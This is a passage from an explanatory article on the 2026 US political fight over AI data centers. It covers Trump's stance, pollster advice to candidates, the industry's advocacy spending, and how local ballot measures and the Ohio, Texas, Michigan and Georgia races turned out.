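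There doesn't seem to be a public count of where refused projects end up, but outcomes have varied. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. A local refusal also didn't stop the developer in Saline, Michigan. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state.

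Other projects stopped, at least for a time. Opponents halted the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, which Power the Future cites as one of the industry's largest losses. In July 2026, Diode withdrew its proposal for a data center near Cedar Creek Lake in Texas after concluding that it didn't meet Abbott's directives or the community's expectations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). A company that withdraws from one site can still build elsewhere, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily reduce the nation's computing power.

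Moving projects to other states is getting harder, though. Texas, one of the states Trump had expected to take New York's projects, paused approvals in August. Trump responded in an interview with Punchbowl News that "there are other communities that want it", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Some of those communities may be in other countries. In a Public First poll of 15 large nations, cited by the Washington Examiner in June, American voters were the least supportive of data centers, at 26%. Public support does not mean a country has sites with power, but if more states follow New York and Texas, developers will have more reason to look abroad.

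## How did Republicans, Democrats and the industry respond?

Trump's staff defended the post, but Republicans in several important races kept calling for limits on data centers. Democrats used the post against Republicans, though they disagreed among themselves about how strict the limits should be. AI companies and investors were starting a gentler campaign to persuade the public. By late October Trump was telling developers to pay people living near their projects, but he kept pushing for more data centers.

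### Republican candidates

Vance defended the president's position that Monday, just before flying to Michigan to campaign for Republicans, including Senate nominee Mike Rogers. RealClearPolitics reports that in August Rogers became the first Republican to call for a one-year moratorium on data centers, and that he later said he meant only in Michigan. That made it an easy promise, since a US senator has no vote on a statewide halt, which Michigan's legislature and governor would decide.

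Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate nominee in Texas, also tried to distance himself from the companies building data centers, according to The Week. Governor Abbott had already made that easier by ordering his audit and saying Texas would phase out its tax incentives for data centers. A Republican operative told The Hill that Trump's advocacy "does cause some challenges for members".

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had a harder time because he had championed data centers as lieutenant governor. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic former senator running against him, attacked him for it in ads. Husted didn't respond to the ads, but he soon introduced a Ratepayer Protection Act that would force data centers nationwide to pay for their own energy infrastructure. Trump's pledge, which has nearly the same name, is voluntary.

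In a leaked August memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It said its polling showed that attacks over data centers worked much better than traditional ones. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the committee predicted that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". That sounds like a warning to the industry as much as to Republicans. Mark Weaver, a Republican consultant in Ohio, thought the issue still ranked low among those that would decide people's votes.

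Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, gave the most detailed advice in a two-page memo to Republican candidates on September 14, two weeks after the post. According to *Scoop* (Isenstadt, 2026), an Axios article, he called "unqualified support for building more AI data centers" a losing position and told candidates never to say "I support building more data centers" because the clip would end up in an attack ad.

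Fabrizio offered a script with three steps. The candidate first agrees that voters are right to worry about bills, the grid and water, then promises to oppose any project that makes families subsidize it or harms the surrounding area. Only then does the candidate say that a project can go ahead if the company supplies its own power, protects other customers and safeguards local water. Fabrizio wrote that the order matters because it "adopts voters' concerns as the approval standard". He also warned candidates not to lead with jobs or China or dismiss local concerns, all of which Trump had done in his post.

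Fabrizio's own polling found that 61% of registered voters would allow construction with conditions and 28% would prohibit data centers. Without conditions, voters opposed more construction by 65% to 24%. These results are consistent with the polls showing heavy opposition to a data center nearby, since someone can want the country to allow data centers under strict rules and still not want to live next to one.

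Part of the memo also undercut the president's policy. Fabrizio said candidates had to make clear that the conditions were enforceable and not voluntary commitments from technology companies, but Trump's main answer on electricity bills was such a commitment. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, made the same criticism openly, telling RealClearPolitics that the White House needed a "compassionate tone" and "strict guardrails, not voluntary pledges". He also suggested that telling the other person they are wrong doesn't improve a relationship.

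### Trump's defenders and critics on the right

The White House's defense was milder than the post. Spokesman Davis Ingle told Mitchell, of the conservative Daily Signal, that Trump was turning data centers into "engines of growth and opportunity" for communities "that want them". His wording allows for towns to refuse data centers and doesn't insult them for it. Ingle also said that Trump was "requiring data centers to pay for their own power, water, and utilities", which isn't true, because the Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary and doesn't cover water.

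Two days after the post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the industry for the backlash, saying it had done a "terrible job of explaining themselves". Taylor Budowich, a former Trump aide who now promotes data centers, said the president was listening to people's concerns while "leveling with them about the truth", though the post mentions none of those concerns.

Matthew Continetti's Wall Street Journal column was the fullest defense from a conservative writer. He asked Republicans to deal with reasonable complaints and warned them against going down an "antigrowth, antidevelopment rabbit hole". His political advice was closer to Fabrizio's memo than to Trump's post.

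Steve Bannon was far more hostile, though he criticized the companies rather than Trump. He told Mitchell that "Big Tech oligarchs" had tried to "muscle local communities" and had behaved worst in the rural and exurban places where Trump's support is strongest. He thought they had never explained to each town the economics, the energy and water use, or what the data centers were for. He said he was "adamantly opposed" to data centers unless the companies could make a compelling case, including about what happens after construction ends.

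He also called data centers "an 80/20 issue or an 85/15 issue" at the local level. That is close to the split Annenberg and CNBC found among people who took a side, though more lopsided than the headline figures.

Trump's post drew "rare frustration and confusion" from his followers on Truth Social, according to Axios. People who reply to a post aren't a representative sample, but CNBC's October poll also found that more people who identified with the MAGA movement opposed a nearby data center than supported one. *It’s Donald Trump Versus MAGA On Data Centers* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Wired as writing that Trump's base was "running in the opposite direction". CNBC's poll found a milder division, with nearly a third of MAGA respondents taking neither side.

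### How Democrats used the post, and where they disagreed

Democrats saw Trump's support for data centers as a "gift", The Hill reported. Within a day or so, they were using the post to describe AI as a project that billionaires were forcing on ordinary Americans, according to Axios. Brown's ads against Husted were already raising the issue, but the post let Democrats tie Republican candidates who wanted limits on data centers to a party leader who was mocking the people asking for those limits.

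Michael McGovern, president of the group Innovation Ohio, called data centers "a generational opportunity for Democrats" to win over rural and exurban voters, many of whom had long voted Republican. He thought the buildings brought together voters' concerns about the economy, corruption and power. Dane Strother, a Democratic strategist, also saw them as a focus for broader unease about AI but stressed that reactions differed by region. He said that data centers in Montana had met extreme opposition, while others were going up in Louisiana without a stir. (Some residents of Holly Ridge, Louisiana, where Meta is building one, do oppose it.)

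Democrats attacked Trump's position but had not agreed on one of their own. McGovern doesn't support an outright ban. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had scorned the national moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. Governor Hochul had chosen a temporary pause. In Pennsylvania, Governor Shapiro chose to set conditions instead, and RealClearPolitics described the state's new rules as the strictest in the country.

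Michigan Democrats had the same argument over the $16 billion project in Saline. In June, Representative Rashida Tlaib attacked Governor Gretchen Whitmer for supporting it, Kelley and Komer (2026) reported in *Massive Saline data center project receives backlash, mixed responses*. On July 15, the day after Hochul's order, Whitmer proposed safeguards meant to make data centers pay the full cost of their construction and operation without raising costs for residents, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Gov. Whitmer proposes new data center safeguards for Michigan* (2026).

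By September, Rogers, Michigan's Republican Senate nominee, wanted a statewide pause on data centers, while the state's Democratic governor wanted them to go ahead under conditions. Rogers's Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, also faced voters' questions about data centers. In a televised appearance that month, he discussed the federal policies he wanted enforced (FOX 2 Detroit, *Abdul El-Sayed on protecting Michigan neighborhoods from data centers*, 2026).

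A moratorium and conditions on construction can have similar effects. A moratorium that ends when new rules are ready leads to conditions, and conditions that few companies can meet will stop most projects. Whitmer's demand that companies pay their full costs is also close to what Fabrizio was telling Republicans to say. The politicians still disagreed about whether construction should continue while they wrote the rules, and whether any rules could make a hyperscale data center acceptable.

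In a poll by Echelon Insights, 52% of voters wanted local governments to ban data centers. Support for a ban fell to 34% when the question described data centers that funded schools and property-tax cuts and invested in local water projects. Because the question combined several benefits, the poll doesn't show which one changed people's minds. Respondents also had to assume that the companies would deliver those benefits, which opponents doubt.

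### The industry's campaign

Build American AI, an advocacy group that describes itself as bipartisan, had $50 million ready to defend data centers in important states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, and was also launching a new super PAC to support candidates who agree with it. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

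The group was relying on the promise of jobs, lower taxes and an industrial revival, much the same benefits that Trump promised. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Mitchell that he thought the administration had communicated well about data centers, and called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge "a huge step in the right direction". Fabrizio would presumably have advised the group to start with bills and water, but the evidence for that is mixed, since lower property taxes did almost as well as power and water in the Rainey Center's test of arguments.

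Around the time of Trump's post, Gavin Baker, a prominent investor, made a different kind of case for data centers in a post on X. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips fill many data centers, quickly shared it. Three of Baker's six points were on subjects that Trump's post didn't mention.

| Subject | Trump's post | Baker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Nothing | Closed-loop cooling and recycled water can sharply cut use, and new projects should have to use them |
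| Taxes | "Far lower taxes" | Property taxes can bring in enough to outweigh sales-tax exemptions |
| Jobs | "Jobs all over the place" | Electricians, plumbers, welders and other contractors gain work, which makes their unions allies |
| Power | Nothing | Large-load tariffs and ratepayer agreements can make data centers pay for the capacity they need |
| Environment | Nothing | Gas, renewables and batteries can meet demand now, with a later move toward solar and storage |
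| Towns | Communities that refuse want to be "backwards and poor" | Struggling towns can benefit, as Quincy has |

Baker treated the opponents' complaints as problems that could be solved, while Trump faulted the opponents themselves. Someone worried about a well could doubt Baker's argument and ask the developer which cooling system the site would use, but Trump's post gives that person nothing to check. Baker was also willing to accept water regulation, which lets an official support data centers and still demand something from the company.

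Several of his points are weaker than they look because a closed-loop system can still rely on a cooling tower, large-load tariffs don't always cover region-wide price increases, and few towns resemble Quincy. Axios' summary of his case also includes nothing about noise or people who dislike AI itself.

Some of the anger is about how companies behaved before the public debate began. RealClearPolitics reports that developers routinely used non-disclosure agreements, so some residents learned about a data center only when construction was under way. An AI advocate whom Mitchell didn't name said that people felt "so powerless" over what technology had done to their lives that opposing data centers had become a way to take back some control. Better advertising is unlikely to help much with either complaint. Companies could do more by publishing their plans early and giving residents a real chance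 to change or reject them.

Opposition in POLITICO's poll reached its highest level of the year in October, and there is no sign that the campaign had reversed public opinion by then. The campaign may have kept opposition from rising further, but national polls can't show whether it did, and they are a poor way to measure the effect of advertising in three states.

### Whether Trump changed course

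On September 14, the same day Fabrizio sent his memo, Trump said "it's all a hoax" and called data centers "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". He said they made people and states wealthy.

On September 29, Trump had lunch at the White House with technology leaders including Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Afterward he took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A reporter asked whether his support for data centers might hurt Republicans in November. He replied that the companies would make communities "happy" and were "going to be making massive contributions" to them.

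He gave no amounts. The agreement he and the executives signed that day was about the safety of AI systems, and none of its reported terms would lower electricity bills for data centers' neighbors or pay for a town's water pipes. The companies promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behaved as intended, and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems. These promises were voluntary too. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* described the agreement as "morally binding".

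The bigger change came three weeks later, on October 20, when Trump told reporters that residents or local teachers could receive a payout from data centers. The next day he urged companies on Truth Social to "MAKE DEALS" with the towns that host them and to pay a "dividend" to the community, individuals or both, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). He wrote that data centers "highly unpopular in a certain area" had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck", as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026).

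In August Trump had said that refusing a data center made sense only for people who wanted to be poor. Now he accepted that data centers could be very unpopular and that companies might have to offer residents something extra. He had moved from blaming the communities to asking the companies to act. This was a real change in his argument, but it didn't become a policy. EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) pointed out that he gave no amount, timetable or eligibility rules, and didn't name any project where a deal had changed people's minds.

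A dividend could be affordable in a small town. Paying $10,000 to each of 8,500 people, about the population of Quincy, would cost $85 million, less than 1% of the price of a $10 billion campus. In a county of 300,000 people, the same payment would cost $3 billion. The company would have to decide how close people must live to qualify, and those just outside the boundary might hear the same fans and get nothing. A local dividend also wouldn't compensate households hundreds of miles away that pay more for power because the region is short of it.

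Offering residents money can also backfire. Those who received an earlier offer of $10,000 called it a bribe, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump says data centers should pay locals to get them on side*.

That week Trump also said that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026). He had made a similar demand in July, but there was still no mandate, only the voluntary pledge.

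### The $10,000 checks

On October 26, eight days before the election, Roop Raj of Fox 2 Detroit asked Trump about data centers in Michigan and Rogers's call for a moratorium. Trump answered with a story about a Louisiana community that had opposed a data center until the residents were paid. He said everyone living there "got a check for $10,000" and was delighted. Raj replied that people in Saline weren't getting paid.

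David Hammer, an investigative reporter at WWL-TV in New Orleans, found no evidence that anyone in Louisiana had received such a check. Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that brokers these projects, told him it knew of no direct payments to residents. Its spokesperson, Emma Wagner, said she would "be shouting it from the rooftops" if there were any. Two Holly Ridge residents who oppose Meta's data center there, Tatiana Thompson and Diane Cobb, said they had received nothing from Meta or anyone else. Raw Story's *Trump claim shredded as demonstrably false by local TV station* (2026) relays Hammer's findings and reports that the White House did not immediately respond when asked to clarify the remark.

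Wagner guessed that Trump was thinking of bonuses for public school teachers in Richland Parish, which includes Holly Ridge. A jump in the parish's sales tax receipts paid for the bonuses, which were as high as $50,000, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *The Teachers Getting $50,000 Bonuses Thanks to a Massive Meta Data Center*. Her guess is plausible, since Trump had mentioned payments to teachers six days earlier. He might also have conflated the bonuses with $10,000 checks that the developer of a Pennsylvania project was offering residents, which Budowich's group had publicized around the time of the August post.

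The bonuses are a large benefit for the teachers who got them, but they didn't go to everyone. They came from tax revenue, not from a deal between Meta and its neighbors, and they may not last, because that revenue rose during construction and will probably fall when it ends.

Trump correctly said in the same interview that taxes are falling in some places with data centers. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, construction of a Hut 8 data center raised sales tax revenue by 10%, and the parish cut tax rates for residents and businesses. The same caution applies to tax cuts that depend on construction.

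He also told Raj that data centers now "make their own electricity" because of what he did. But Entergy Louisiana, the local utility, wants permission to build more than 5 gigawatts of power plants to supply Meta's Louisiana site. Entergy estimates that its other customers could save $4 billion over the 20-year Meta contract, though few details of the contract are public. Opponents fear that ratepayers will pay for some of the $20 billion in new infrastructure.

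## How did people vote on data centers after the post?

Voters chose to limit data centers in nearly every place that voted on them directly. In several states they also elected Democrats who had campaigned against data centers. But Democrats gained ground nationwide that day, and Trump's unpopularity probably explains more of those victories than data centers do. There is no good evidence that the post changed any result, and voters were already rejecting data centers before he wrote it.

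### The recall in Independence

On September 1, the day after Trump's post, voters in one district of Independence, Missouri, recalled their city councilman, John Perkins. He had angered them by voting for tax incentives for a data center planned by Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power. 68% voted to remove him, according to Talking Points Memo's *Local Pol Bounced Hard Over Data Center* (2026). Tech Brew put the tax break at more than $6 billion and noted that Perkins was years away from reelection. Voters had elected him five times, according to Palmer (2026), in *Independence Councilman John Perkins to learn recall vote fate*. Perkins thought a disagreement over one issue shouldn't be enough to unseat him, Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city vote to recall council member* reported.

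*Independence councilman faces September recall vote over data center support* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the council set the recall date on July 6, before Trump's post. Opponents had filed a petition in March for a referendum on the tax break, but the city replied that its charter didn't allow one. A judge ruled for the city on March 25, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The recall still gave residents a vote on a councilman who had approved the deal.

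Other council members had also supported the project, but only Perkins faced a recall (Palmer, 2026, *After voting for Independence data center, council member faces recall election*). The result therefore reflects the views of one district, not the whole city.

Other local officials had already lost their seats this way. In April, voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out all four council members who had supported a proposed AI data center, according to KSST's *For Some City Councils, A Vote for Data Centers* (2026). Residents then petitioned to recall the mayor and three councilmen. Carbery's *Festus City Council derails recalls* reports that the council refused in June, by votes of 4 to 3, to put those recalls on the ballot. One of the petitioners went to court.

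### The 41 measures of November 3

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia's review of the results, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that supported data centers.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
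|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Set zoning rules where there were none | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Passed |
| Require a public vote on big projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Passed |
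| Require financial guarantees | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Passed |
| Express opposition (non-binding) | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Express support (non-binding) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Failed |
| Rezone land for industry | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Failed |
| Allow data centers in a new area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Failed |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Failed |
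| Require extra review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

Limits on data centers won whether they required a yes or a no vote, so unsure voters' tendency to vote no can't explain these results.

Forty out of 41 does sound like more separate verdicts than it was. Nine of the questions were non-binding, and all four of Wilmington's were about land for a single $6 billion project. Leaving out the non-binding questions and counting Wilmington once leaves 29 decisions, of which 28 favored limits. Just over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio. (Other counts differ a little. Fortune found 45 measures, again with one exception, as quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), and Ruddock wrote of thirteen states.)

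In Ohio, Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton passed with more than 70% of the vote. Her group had supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned them outright, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

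Some of the measures that passed still allow a data center if residents support it. Janesville, a city in southern Wisconsin, owns the site where General Motors ran an assembly plant from 1919 to 2008. A developer, Viridian Partners, had proposed an 11-building, 800-megawatt data center campus there at an estimated cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Any project on the site that costs more than $450 million now needs voters' approval, but Viridian could still try to persuade a majority.

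Grove City, near Columbus, adopted a similar rule for any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than 500,000 gallons of water daily. Meta's 1,500-acre, 1-gigawatt campus in Indiana would be 30 times the acreage limit and 50 times the power limit. Rules like these also give developers a strong reason to make the deals with residents that Trump recommended in October, since they have to offer enough to win half the town's votes.

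Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires developers of hyperscale data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. The guarantees are meant to protect Perry if developers break their promises and the money Trump asked towns to count on doesn't come.

In Boulder City, Nevada, residents voted against adding data centers to the approved uses for the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Their vote doesn't bind the federal government, which had already approved a data center on its own land inside the city's boundaries.

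### Harwood, Clarksville and the votes still to come

Voters in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rejected a proposed review requirement for large projects by 325 to 105. The details in Greenwood (2026), *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, don't quite fit its headline. The measure would have required an independent technical review and at least one public hearing before the city could approve a large project of any kind. The city would also have had to publish more information and justify its decision in writing. The measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building on 320 acres the city rezoned in 2025.

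Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said it could have affected other businesses and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size". A voter could agree with him and still dislike data centers. Mike Swartz, who supported the measure, said the speed of the Applied Digital project had "blindsided" residents. Supporters also said a campaign against the measure played a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Still, three-quarters of voters in a town next to a data center rejected a measure that would have made the next one harder to build, so the result is at least mildly good news for the industry.

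The industry won a clearer victory in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1. Voters there allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). In such deals, the city typically owns the property and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bonds. The company makes agreed payments in place of property tax. The $55 billion ceiling is more than eight times the project's reported cost of $6.6 billion, perhaps because it has to cover new servers for many years.

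Clarksville voted because residents had collected 425 signatures against each of two ordinances that the council passed in July. McCauley (2026) pointed out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the vote wasn't on whether to build the data center. Construction had started earlier in the year, and the project met no opposition until developers began clearing trees, according to Platt (2026) in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*. A resident who disliked the data center might have concluded that it was coming anyway and that the city should at least keep its deal.

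With Clarksville's two measures added to McCauley's count, voters favored limits in 46 of the 49 data center measures they had decided in 2026 by early December. Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on December 8. A week later, Mandan, North Dakota, will decide whether to ban data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more. Stark Power wants to build a data center and a gas-fired power plant there. At a public meeting in August, residents worried about infrastructure costs, constant noise and how close the site is to schools (Achterling, 2026, *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*). Mandan's vote will be the better test of opinion in North Dakota, because the measure is about data centers and would apply to a project that still needs the city's approval.

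### Why these towns aren't typical

The places that voted aren't a random sample of the country. A town has little reason to hold a referendum on data centers if nobody there minds them or no developer has approached it. Getting on the ballot usually takes a petition, so votes tend to happen where opponents are numerous and organized. Ballotpedia reports that opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so there was no vote.

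Strong opposition can also prevent a public vote. In Mason, Michigan, 700 people signed a petition against an ordinance that they thought regulated data centers too weakly. The council repealed the ordinance by 4 votes to 2, so residents did not have to vote on it.

National polls, which don't have this problem, also found that most people opposed a data center nearby. In Ohio, 71% of residents favored a temporary ban on new construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, Trapnell reports. So the Ohio towns that voted probably weren't very different from the rest of the state, although a temporary ban is a milder step than most of them took. Many towns could still be willing to approve a data center despite the national average, and the ballot measures are a poor way to find them.

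### The Ohio Senate race

Ohio's Senate race was the most prominent contest in which data centers were a main line of attack. The state has more than 200 operating data centers. Sherrod Brown, a three-term Democratic senator, lost his seat in 2024 to the Republican Bernie Moreno by 50.1% to 46.5%. In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other seat, in a special election to finish the term JD Vance gave up to become vice president. The Republican governor had appointed Jon Husted to that seat in January 2025.

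Brown's advertisements called Husted the "face of data centers in Ohio". In a memo sent on August 18, the National Republican Senatorial Committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", Bedayn and colleagues reported. The memo also called them a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" and said of the attack, "Brown is using it because it works."

The memo suggested that Republicans support a data center only if the community approved it in a local vote and the data center paid for its own power, water and other utilities. Voters might prefer that position to a Democrat's call to stop all construction, it said. Thirteen days later, Trump told communities that the only reason to refuse a data center was a wish to be "backwards and poor". Because he leads the party, his insult makes it hard for Republicans to campaign on letting communities decide.

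The memo is good evidence of what Republican strategists feared but weaker evidence of how people would vote. The committee had a reason to sound alarmed, since it needed money for an expensive race and the industry had plenty of it. *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Republicans spent more than $200 million on advertising to defend Husted. The total for both sides passed $500 million.

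Brown beat Husted by about two points. When CNN projected the result, with 88% of the estimated vote in, Brown led 48.5% to 46.6%, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*. The Associated Press had him ahead 48.6% to 46.5% with 87% in, according to Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*. The remaining ballots could change the margin slightly.

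Husted would have won if just under 1% of all voters had chosen him instead of Brown, since each switch closes the gap by two votes. Months of advertising about data centers could plausibly have moved at least that many people, but so could grocery prices, Brown's long record in the state, and Trump. In a race this close, more than one of these may have been decisive, so finding that one was doesn't rule out the others.

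Zuckerman and Tobias wrote that affordability and data centers were both major issues in the campaign. But David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." He said Trump's disapproval rating was about 20 points higher than his approval rating. Trump had carried Ohio by 11.2 points two years earlier.

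### Texas, Michigan, Georgia and elsewhere

Opposing data centers was not enough for some prominent Republicans to win. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had turned against the industry in August, lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could act. Ken Paxton, who had also distanced himself from developers, lost the Texas Senate race to James Talarico. In Michigan, Mike Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, even though Rogers had called for a year-long moratorium before El-Sayed came out in favor of a local one.

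| Contest | The Republican, who lost | The Democrat, who won |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Senate | Husted had promoted data centers, then proposed making them pay for their own energy infrastructure | Brown attacked Husted's record on them |
| Texas, governor | Abbott had promoted them, then paused approvals | Hinojosa wanted a moratorium until lawmakers acted |
| Texas, Senate | Paxton distanced himself from developers | Talarico wanted to end their sales-tax exemption |
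| Michigan, Senate | Rogers wanted a one-year moratorium in the state | El-Sayed backed a local moratorium and federal rules |

Voters may not have believed Republicans who changed their minds so late, especially while Trump was still promoting data centers, or the issue may have mattered less than the candidates thought. The results fit both explanations, but they do show that opposing data centers didn't protect these candidates from a bad year for their party.

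The link between data centers and the vote looks strongest in Georgia, which elects the people who regulate its utilities. Electricity bills were a major issue in the 2025 special elections, when Democrats flipped two of the five seats on the state's Public Service Commission. Ruddock reports that they held those seats in November 2026 and flipped a third, taking control for the first time since 1996. Commissioners help decide who pays for the power plants that data centers need, so voters worried about their bills had good reason to vote on that issue. But the first two seats flipped the year before Trump's post. Georgia's new governor, the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause in data center construction.

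In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Tiffany had described data centers as "exciting new technology" in January and voted for a bill to speed up their construction. Crowley had said Wisconsin could become a global data hub, but also that local communities must have a veto. Bedayn and colleagues reported that both candidates wanted stricter regulation and neither supported a moratorium. The race was therefore a poor test of whether voters wanted construction to stop.

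The results in Michigan and Pennsylvania are some evidence against a large effect. Both states had Democratic governors who had supported big data center projects, and Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer still wanted construction to go ahead with conditions. Democrats nevertheless won the Michigan House and the Pennsylvania Senate from Republicans. Many voters may not have known or cared that a Democratic governor had helped the developers.

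The industry's spending doesn't seem to have achieved much either. Groups linked to the super PAC Leading the Future spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and Ruddock, who favors limits on data centers, wrote that they gained little from it. The national swing against Republicans could partly explain this, since it would have defeated many of their candidates with or without the industry's help.

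### Did data centers change any of these results?

Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide by the afternoon of November 5 and had increased their numbers in 54 chambers across 33 states, according to Bonatesta. Republicans hadn't increased theirs in any. Democrats gained 308 seats in 2018, during Trump's first term, when data centers weren't a national issue. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms, and it loses more when the president is unpopular.

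Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living could both explain a swing this broad, because they affect voters in most of the country. Data centers probably mattered most where someone wanted to build one or where people blamed them for higher bills, so they more likely explain a few extra points in some places than the whole swing.

Asking voters which issues mattered to them doesn't settle the question. In a Quinnipiac poll in June, about four in ten voters mentioned data centers when asked what was important to their choice in the House elections. That is a lot for an issue that had barely figured in earlier campaigns, but voters can call many things important, and Bedayn and colleagues noted that data centers ranked behind the cost of living. A poll that asks for one top issue, as exit polls often do, could understate the importance of data centers, because someone furious about paying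 for a data center's electricity could reasonably answer "the cost of living." El-Sayed encouraged voters to see data centers and the cost of living as the same issue.

The candidates' own polling and POLITICO's October poll both suggest that the issue could change how people vote. In POLITICO's poll, a candidate lost support by backing data center construction. But people answering a poll have just heard the candidate's position. In an election, many voters won't know it, and those who do may care more about something else.

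### Did the post?

An effect of the post is even harder to find. Voters favored limits in all four data center measures they had decided by August 11, according to Ballotpedia (2026). In one of them, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose in April to require public approval before the city creates large special tax districts. Because the side favoring limits had already won every vote, Ballotpedia's count of which side won couldn't show much of an increase in support after that.

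The number of measures grew quickly. In mid-August Ballotpedia listed eight as certain for the 2026 ballot, including four that voters had already decided, and was tracking 17 more that might qualify. By November 3 voters had decided 47, at least 22 of which were on neither list in August. Most of the November campaigns were probably under way before Trump posted, because petitions take weeks to circulate and officials need time to check the signatures and print the ballots. Some measures may have been missing from the August lists because Ballotpedia was slow to hear about small towns.

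Democrats were already tying Republicans to Trump on data centers before the post. Aaron Ford, their candidate for governor of Nevada, was using Trump's August 19 remarks to say that Trump and Governor Joe Lombardo were in "lockstep on data centers". The post gave Democrats a more insulting quotation, which might have made their ads more effective. In Ohio even a tiny improvement could have mattered, but nobody has shown that the quotation helped.

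Precinct results could help separate the effect of data centers from the national swing. A researcher could compare how Brown's margin changed from 2024 to 2026 in precincts near a proposed data center and in similar precincts without one. Suppose it improved by 8 points near the proposed sites and by 5 points elsewhere. Anger at Trump and high prices should have affected both groups about equally, so the extra 3 points might come from data centers. If Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, gained the same extra 3 points, Brown's ads about Husted probably weren't the reason.

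The comparison would have to account for turnout, because a ballot measure can bring out people who would otherwise stay home. It would also miss people who live far from a proposed site but voted over electricity bills. A better way to measure the ads' effect would be to compare neighboring counties in different television markets, if Brown ran many more data center ads in one market than in the other.

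None of this would isolate the effect of the post, which reached every county at once. To do that, a pollster would need to have interviewed the same voters shortly before August 31 and again in September, and asked whether they had heard about the post. Even then, the people who noticed it might have been the ones already changing their minds. An experiment could avoid that problem by showing the post to a random half of a group of voters and asking all of them how they would vote. It would measure the effect of reading the post, but not how many Ohioans saw it or still remembered it in November.
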